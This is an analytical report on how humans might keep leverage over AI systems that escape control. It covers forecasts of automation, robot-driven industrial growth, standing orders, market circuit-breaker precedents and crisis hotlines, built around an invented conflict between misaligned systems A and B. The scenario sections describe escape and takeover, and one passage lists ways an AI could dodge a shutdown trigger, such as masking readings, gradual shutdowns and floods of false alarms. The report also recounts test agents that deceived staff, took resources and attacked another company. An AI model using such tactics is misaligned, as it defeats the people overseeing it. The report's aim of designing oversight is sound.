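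Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median forecast of 2040. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips. Erdil accepts that better AI would use those chips more efficiently, but doubts that each gain would lead to further gains for long enough to produce something like ten years of progress in six months.

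Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs sooner while clinical trials still take years. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers by leading AI agents. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an earlier paper by two of the three, also argues that adoption will be slow, and compares AI to electricity and the internet.

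This is a good reason to expect that systems like A, B and C would take a long time to gain control of industry, but a weaker reason to expect their rivalry to be slow afterwards. B would not wait for a regulator or retrain a workforce before it changed a production line. Slow organisations also put humans at a disadvantage in a conflict, because the officials who argued until Friday work in them.

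Early automation of research would have one advantage for humans. If misaligned systems escaped control in 2028, there would be few capable robots and people would still do most physical work, whereas by 2040 robots might already run the power stations. But governments would have much less time to prepare for an escape in 2028, so the shortage of robots is not a good reason to hope for early automation.

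### Could industry speed up too?

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for the think tank Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that physical production could also speed itself up once robots can build more robots. They expect this to begin after AI research has accelerated, and to be slower at first. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to make millions of robots.

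At first, AI would direct human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better individual performance could double output, better organisation could triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs could double it again, increasing output about tenfold in total. Robots would then replace the workers. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double, and Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the first doubling under full automation would take about one year. Binder (2026) reaches a similar figure from data on US industry in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*.

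The growth rate would then rise. Drawing on experience in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that it would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it took three doublings, the first three would take a year each, the next three six months each, and so on, and the doubling time would fall below a month after about five and a half years. If it took one, this would happen in just under two years, and if it took five, in a little over nine. They suggest that the doubling time would eventually reach a lower limit of days or weeks, based partly on how quickly fruit flies multiply.

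| Doubling time | Time to regrow a lost fifth of capacity |
|---|---|
| 6 years | 23 months |
| 1 year | 4 months |
| 1 month | 10 days |
| 1 week | 2¼ days |

In the worked example, humans need ten days to respond. A system whose industry doubled every month could replace A's loss in about the same time.

Davidson and Hadshar call their note rough, and the later stages are much more speculative than the first. Wartime records show that production of a single item can grow very fast. Denain and Rivière use these records to estimate that output of mature types of robot could double every 10 to 16 months after a sudden rise in demand. But the United States multiplied its output of fighter planes by drawing on a huge existing economy, which grew by less than 20% a year. An industrial explosion needs the mines, power stations and machine tools to grow at the same rate as the robots. Davidson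 and Hadshar reply that shortages of resources have never stopped economic growth for long, because people found substitutes. That is a fair point about growth over decades, but it is weaker for growth over months. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, also discusses natural resources as a possible limit.

### When bottlenecks protect humans

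Slow construction helps people only if they carry out the slow steps or can block them. In the invented case, B already runs the chip plants and A would need three and a half years to build one, so the delay restrains A and gives B leverage. People have leverage where they still staff power stations and repair cables.

Even there, A could buy the cooperation of some of the workers. During the stage when AI directs human labour, millions of people might do essential work for A or B without being able to influence either. A strike by one crew would achieve little if another crew took the job.

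How much stockpiles weaken the protection depends on what people withhold. A data centre stops almost at once without electricity, but many keep enough diesel for a day or two. If the crews cut A's power on Saturday morning, its sites might run until Sunday or Monday, delaying the effect of the human response. Chips last for years, so an embargo on new ones would hardly affect A unless the conflict were long. Spare cooling equipment could cut A's recovery time from months to the days needed to install it.

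Spare equipment is expensive, and a system that kept a fifth of its capacity idle would grow more slowly than a rival that used all of its own, so stockpiles might stay small in peacetime. But a system planning an attack would have reason to build them up first, so a sudden rise in orders for generators and cooling units could be an early sign of conflict.

Robots could remove the protection altogether. Suppose A needed 100,000 capable humanoid robots to run the power stations and repair the cables it depends on. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, so 100,000 would take more than six years at that rate. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's supply of precision gearboxes would allow about 500,000 a year, which would cut the wait to ten weeks. They think 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. At two million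 a year, 100,000 robots would take 18 days to make.

They assume that ordinary managers and workers run the expansion. They calculate that making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant, 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to operate them. People could refuse to do that work, but they would have to refuse before the robots could replace them, and they might not yet know that A was misaligned.

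### Evidence that would favour one forecast over another

The forecasts make different predictions for the next few years, so observers should not have to wait until 2040 to compare them.

| Forecast | Would gain support if | Would lose support if |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues: AI replaces the best AI researchers in 2027 | Progress keeps accelerating with little extra computing for research | The speed-up stays near two, or disappears once one allows for extra computing |
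| Erdil: full automation around 2040 | Progress follows the supply of chips | AI research speeds up severalfold on a fixed stock of chips |
| Kapoor and colleagues: organisations set the pace | AI agents still fail at open-ended research, and companies adopt AI slowly | Reviewers accept the agents' papers, and companies reorganise within months |
| Davidson and Hadshar: industry doubles in about a year, then faster | Robots do most of the work in new robot factories, and construction times fall | AI plans the factories, but they take as long to build as before |

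The end of 2027 will be an early test of Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. If AI can do what Erdil expects but is not superintelligent, that would fit his forecast much better than Kokotajlo's. For the research forecasts, the most useful new evidence would be a repeat of METR's assessment at several companies, along with public figures for their spending on research computing.

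None of this directly measures how long a damaged AI system would need to recover without human help. Data centre operators could record how many hours of human work each major repair takes, and how much of that work a robot could do. If fixing a cooling failure took 500 hours of human work in 2027 but only five in 2030, people would have lost most of the leverage they get from doing repairs, even if chip plants still took years to build.

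## Rules agreed in advance: automatic halts, standing orders and enforced delays

A government can decide before a crisis whether a crew should go to a substation, even though it can't make the drive much shorter. A pre-authorized response is an action that people approve in advance and take when a stated condition occurs, without a new decision. In the invented case, three officials argued from Thursday until late on Friday about whether to cut A's power. They could have had the same argument months earlier, without time pressure.

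### The parts of a standing order

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | When to act | Electricity use halves at three of A's sites for an hour, and satellites show the sites giving off less heat |
| Action | What to do | Crews drive to the substations that supply A's other sites and cut the power |
| Authority | Who can start or stop it | Any two of three named officials, each with a deputy |
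| Expiry | When the order lapses | After 90 days, unless ministers renew it |
| Reversal | How to undo it | Crews restore the power if the alarm proves false |

The cooling failed early on Tuesday. Under this order, crews could have reached the substations that afternoon, three days before A began renting capacity from C. The order has to settle the officials' decision in advance as well as send the crews, because the officials agreed only late on Friday, a few hours after A had found new capacity.

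It is easy to forget to give a standing order an expiry date. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that every AI agent have a named owner and an expiry date, because an agent stores an instruction but not the purpose behind it, and keeps running after its owner has moved on. A standing order to cut A's power could similarly outlive its purpose if A later became the only system willing to bargain with people.

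A standing order also misses whatever its drafters did not think of. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose software that checks each action of an AI agent against legal clauses a person has already approved. They point out that an agent could obey a price ceiling and a list of permitted customers and still mislead those customers. Their system sends unclear cases to a person, and if too many arrive, it narrows what the agent may do or asks for a second approver. A learning component can restrict the agent further but can never give it more authority. This one-way rule works for a company, where stopping is usually the safe choice. Officials facing A could not rely on it, because a disloyal adviser with the power to block the standing order could protect A.

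### How such rules have worked

| Rule | Did the trigger fire in time? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses in single securities, August 2015 | Yes, but far too often | Some funds traded well below their value |
| US market-wide halts, March 2020 | Yes, four times | About 5,000 cancelled options trades |
| China's circuit breaker, January 2016 | Yes, but it probably sped up selling | Two trading days cut short |
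| Eisenhower's advance nuclear authority | It never fired | A risk of mistaken or unauthorized use |
| World Bank pandemic bonds, 2020 | No | Roughly $100 million paid to investors |

After the flash crash of 2010, US exchanges introduced price limits for individual securities. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) explains that software sets a band around the average price of the previous five minutes. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes and reopens with an auction.

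On 24 August 2015, share prices fell sharply at the opening. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, nearly half of the securities held by exchange-traded funds, which follow an index and trade like shares, did not open on time on the New York Stock Exchange. Fund prices then plunged. The automatic-halt rule paused trading 1,278 times that day, including more than a thousand pauses in funds. Financial Advisor puts the usual daily number at fewer than ten.

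The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares three funds that track the S&P 500. Two stayed close to the index futures. The third had two trading pauses, and between them the gap between its buying and selling prices rose to more than 250 times normal. The trouble may have caused the pauses rather than the reverse, but the rules did slow the recovery. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says* reports that one exchange's price bands limited how fast funds could rebound after a pause, which may have led to more delays; one fund paused 11 times.

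The market-wide circuit breaker halts all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% it closes the market for the day. The 7% halt was triggered on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, and on the 16th this happened one second after the market opened. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found that more than 9,000 securities stopped trading promptly each time. The Chicago futures exchange was slower because its staff halted trading by hand, about a minute after hearing the news on a conference call. About 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime.

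The group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. It consisted of the exchanges that run the system, advised by large trading firms, so it was partly judging its own work. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and trading costs rose just after the market reopened, but that more people bought the shares that had fallen furthest. The index fell further after each of the four halts, though nobody can know how far it would have fallen without them.

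Critics also worry about a "magnet effect", in which investors who expect a halt rush to sell before it begins (Fortune, *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week*, 2020). The American evidence is mostly against this. *Circuit breakers and market quality* found that traders held back just before the halts of March 2020.

China fared worse with its circuit breaker, which took effect in January 2016. The rule halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the market reached both limits. On 7 January, it closed after about 15 minutes of trading, and regulators suspended the rule that night. Prices were already falling for other reasons, but once the market reopened at 5% down, anyone who waited risked being unable to sell until the next day.

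The United States had made a similar mistake. In October 1997, its first halt came after a fall of only 4.5%. When trading resumed, prices reached the second limit within 24 minutes, and the market closed for the day. The exchanges later concluded that the limits had been too low and too close together, and raised the lowest to 10%. That proved too high in 2010, when the market fell about 9% without a halt, so they lowered it to 7%. The exchanges could correct their limits because the market survived each crisis, but people who set the wrong trigger for a conflict between A and B might not get another chance.

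### Eisenhower's advance authority and the pandemic bonds

In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower secretly authorized senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him or had cut communications. The aim was to ensure that the Soviet Union could not prevent retaliation by destroying Washington. No commander ever used this authority, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked in an attack.

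The trigger was risky because communications also fail for ordinary reasons. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific for RAND, later wrote that atmospheric conditions regularly cut contact with headquarters, and that some commanders had passed the authority further down. In January 1961, an adviser warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that a subordinate commander who faced a large Soviet attack and could not reach him might start a nuclear war. Kennedy kept the order, and Lyndon Johnson narrowed it in 1968. A similar order about A's power supply should require evidence of an attack as well as a broken connection, since A could easily cut a telephone line.

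The World Bank's pandemic bonds had the opposite fault. The bank sold them in 2017, alongside similar insurance contracts, to raise money quickly for poor countries in an outbreak. Investors received high interest and would lose some or all of their money if a pandemic met certain conditions. For a coronavirus, these included at least 250 deaths, at least 20 of them in a second country, a wait of 12 weeks, and statistical evidence that cases were still growing.

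The firm that checked the payout conditions for the World Bank's pandemic bonds confirmed on 17 April 2020 that COVID-19 had met them all, 11 weeks after WHO had declared an emergency. About $196 million then went to 64 countries, an average of $3 million each. The bonds had paid nothing for the Ebola epidemic of 2018–2020 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which killed more than 2,200 people there but very few in any other country.

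Investors wanted strict conditions because each false alarm would have cost them money. Paying out whenever WHO declared an emergency would have been simpler and much faster, but it would have put WHO under financial pressure with every declaration.

### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose a monitor checks every hour for signs of an opening and has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm at each check. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it produces about 0.9 false alarms. If there are two real openings a year and the monitor detects 80% of them, it also produces 1.6 true alarms, so about 35% of its alarms are false.

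Checking every minute instead of every hour raises the number of false alarms to about 53 a year, or 97% of all alarms, if the errors are independent. It also saves little time, since hourly checks delay detection by only half an hour on average. But one faulty part can cause a long run of false readings, as a computer chip did in June 1980, and people might count these as a single alarm.

Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree helps a lot, provided they do not fail together. If each independently detects 80% of real openings, both detect 64% of them, or 1.28 a year.

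| Monitor | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are false | Greatest harm worth risking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, hourly | 0.9 | 35% | 1.8 times the gain |
| One sensor, every minute | 53 | 97% | 3% of the gain |
| Two independent sensors, every minute | 0.005 | 0.4% | About 240 times the gain |
| Two sensors that share 1% of their errors, every minute | 0.5 | 29% | 2.4 times the gain |

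The last column compares the harm from acting on a false alarm with the gain from acting on a true one. With one sensor checked every minute, an automatic response is worthwhile only if acting on a false alarm does almost no harm. Waking an official or sending a crew to wait at a substation might qualify, but cutting A's power would not. Officials could therefore use a loose trigger for steps that do little harm and a strict one for steps they cannot easily undo.

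Shared errors probably make the table's third row unrealistic for A and B. Two sensors may fail independently by accident, but a system that aims to cause an alarm will try to deceive both.

### Triggers and pauses at AI companies

Since its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI has set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitors find something worrying. The most severe alerts reach people at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It could therefore take an hour to pause the agents, and at the pace of the Hugging Face attack they would carry out about 320 actions in that time. An hour is much better than the 11 days OpenAI took to notice the agents in July, but the pause still depends on people. The company is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers.

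OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause a system, isolate it and approve its restart. The duty to pause is the most important change, because staff had let the test continue after the 27 June alert.

The Institute for Security and Technology proposes seven warning indicators for loss of control, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorized acquisition of resources. It combines them into warning levels from 0 to 5. The levels would help people notice a problem, but they are too vague to trigger a standing order. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, while three or more indicators in a single case can be enough for level 4. The July agents were part of a test, but they deceived people, acquired resources without permission and broke into another company, so officials could reasonably have argued for either level. The institute also warns that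 at the critical levels, the time between detection and intervention may be too short to contain a system.

Several developers have published commitments to add safeguards, or to stop, if a model reaches a certain level of ability. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter security to its new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached such a level. But developers usually judge for themselves whether a trigger has been met, and triggers can take effect late, as METR's review of Anthropic's July models suggests. Competition also weakens these commitments. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.

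Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a model takes four months to build and six to check, and the company starts the next one immediately. The checkers finish the third model in month 22, when the company has built its fifth. The researchers find no natural point at which slow checking means loss of control, so they ask developers to state in advance which checks they must complete before the next step. They also expect developers to manipulate both figures, because rules only change where discretion is used.

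Such a rule would give governments more time to prepare before AI systems escaped control, but it would not extend the time available to act afterwards, when system A designed its own successors without asking anyone.

### How a rival could exploit a known trigger

If B knows that people will cut A's power whenever three of A's sites lose their cooling, an attack on three sites becomes more valuable to B, because people will disable the rest. A standing order meant to exploit a conflict could therefore help start one. B might not need to attack if it could falsify the electricity readings.

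A would try to stay below the trigger. It could run heaters at the damaged sites to keep their electricity use and temperature normal, or shut down other machines gradually so that no reading changed suddenly. Either system could also cause so many harmless alarms that officials raised the threshold or stopped answering.

Secrecy makes this harder. If officials choose a threshold at random between a 10% and a 30% fall in electricity use, A has an even chance of setting off the response when its visible loss is just under 20%. The London Stock Exchange similarly ends its auctions at a slightly random time so that traders cannot plan a last-second order. But three governments would have to share the secret without A reading it, and a secret order cannot deter anyone. Officials might do better to publish the action and keep only the exact trigger secret.

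They could also make the response less useful to B. An order to send crews to the substations of both A and B, and to cut power only after a person has considered who would benefit, would give B less reason to attack, but it would also be slower.

### Measures that lengthen the window

Rules can also slow the AI systems down. IEX, an American stock exchange, sends orders through a coil of fibre-optic cable that delays them by 350 microseconds. The delay gives the exchange time to update some prices before the fastest traders can exploit old ones. It is far too short for a person to react, but it shows that whoever owns the connection can decide how fast others may act.

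In 2015, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a fixed interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, then fill them at one price, so arriving a microsecond earlier would seldom matter. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every few seconds until 2020.

With a longer interval, the crews in the invented case would have arrived in time. If computing capacity had changed hands only at noon on Mondays, A could not have replaced its lost machines until six days after the cooling failed, two days after the crews arrived on Saturday morning.

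In the model of usable openings, a guaranteed delay has the same effect as cutting response time by the same amount. When the rivalry runs 60 times faster than at the start, humans can use only about one opening every 200 years. If every opening lasted seven days longer, they could use about six a year. With a three-day delay, they could use only about one every nine years, so a short delay does little good unless people also respond faster.

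Compulsory waiting periods work on the same principle. US law makes companies wait, usually for 30 days, before completing a large merger. Companies comply because courts can fine them and block the deal. A and C would have no such reason to wait before merging or signing an agreement, and they could trade privately if the official market were too slow. People could enforce a delay only by controlling something the deal depended on, such as the data link between the two systems.

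Limits on computing power would slow the rivals themselves. Cutting the pace of the rivalry from 60 times its original speed to 20 times would raise the number of usable openings from 0.005 to 1.4 a year. But less computing power might reduce the number of copies rather than their speed, which would do less to lengthen windows. Limits also have a major drawback even before any loss of control, because they apply to medical research and to the AI advisers that people might need.

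### Crisis channels

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to send, translate and decode. The two governments opened a direct line in August 1963. It carried written messages rather than calls, which gave translators time to work and leaders time to think. Its first major use was during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when Washington and Moscow exchanged about twenty messages and the United States explained fleet movements that might have looked like preparations to join the fighting.

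A hotline is useful only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. There is no public record yet of the channel being used in a serious crisis.

Being able to compare evidence immediately could save two governments days in a crisis like the one in RAND's exercises, where nobody knew whether China or an AI agent was responsible. OpenAI and Hugging Face did eventually compare evidence, and governments that could do so at once would spend less time suspecting each other while A repaired its cooling.

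The channel would also have to be hard to fake. A could imitate an official's voice or writing, so both ends would need equipment that no AI system could reach and codes exchanged in person. Even then, the channel would only help governments share information and coordinate, and they might still disagree about whether to cut A's power.

### What would still work after humans lost control

| Measure | Do the AI systems have to comply? | Must people set it up beforehand? |
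|---|---|---|
| Standing order to cut power | No, if people control manual switches | The switches, yes. People could write the order later |
| Automatic pause at an AI company | No, while the company controls the machines | Yes |
| Speed bumps and batch auctions | Yes, unless people own the network and can block private deals | Yes |
| Compulsory waiting periods | Yes, unless people control something the deal needs | Usually |
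| Limits on computing power | No, if people control the electricity supply | Limits built into chips, yes. Limits on electricity could come later |
| Crisis channel between governments | No, if it uses separate equipment | Mostly, because secure equipment and codes take time to arrange |

The measures that need no cooperation from the AI systems depend on equipment that people still control. Exchanges test their market-wide halt four times a year, and governments would need similar drills to find out whether the switches work and the crews know where to go. The drills would reveal part of the plan to A, but holding them before A escapes control avoids most of that problem. That is also the only time people can be sure they can install the switches.
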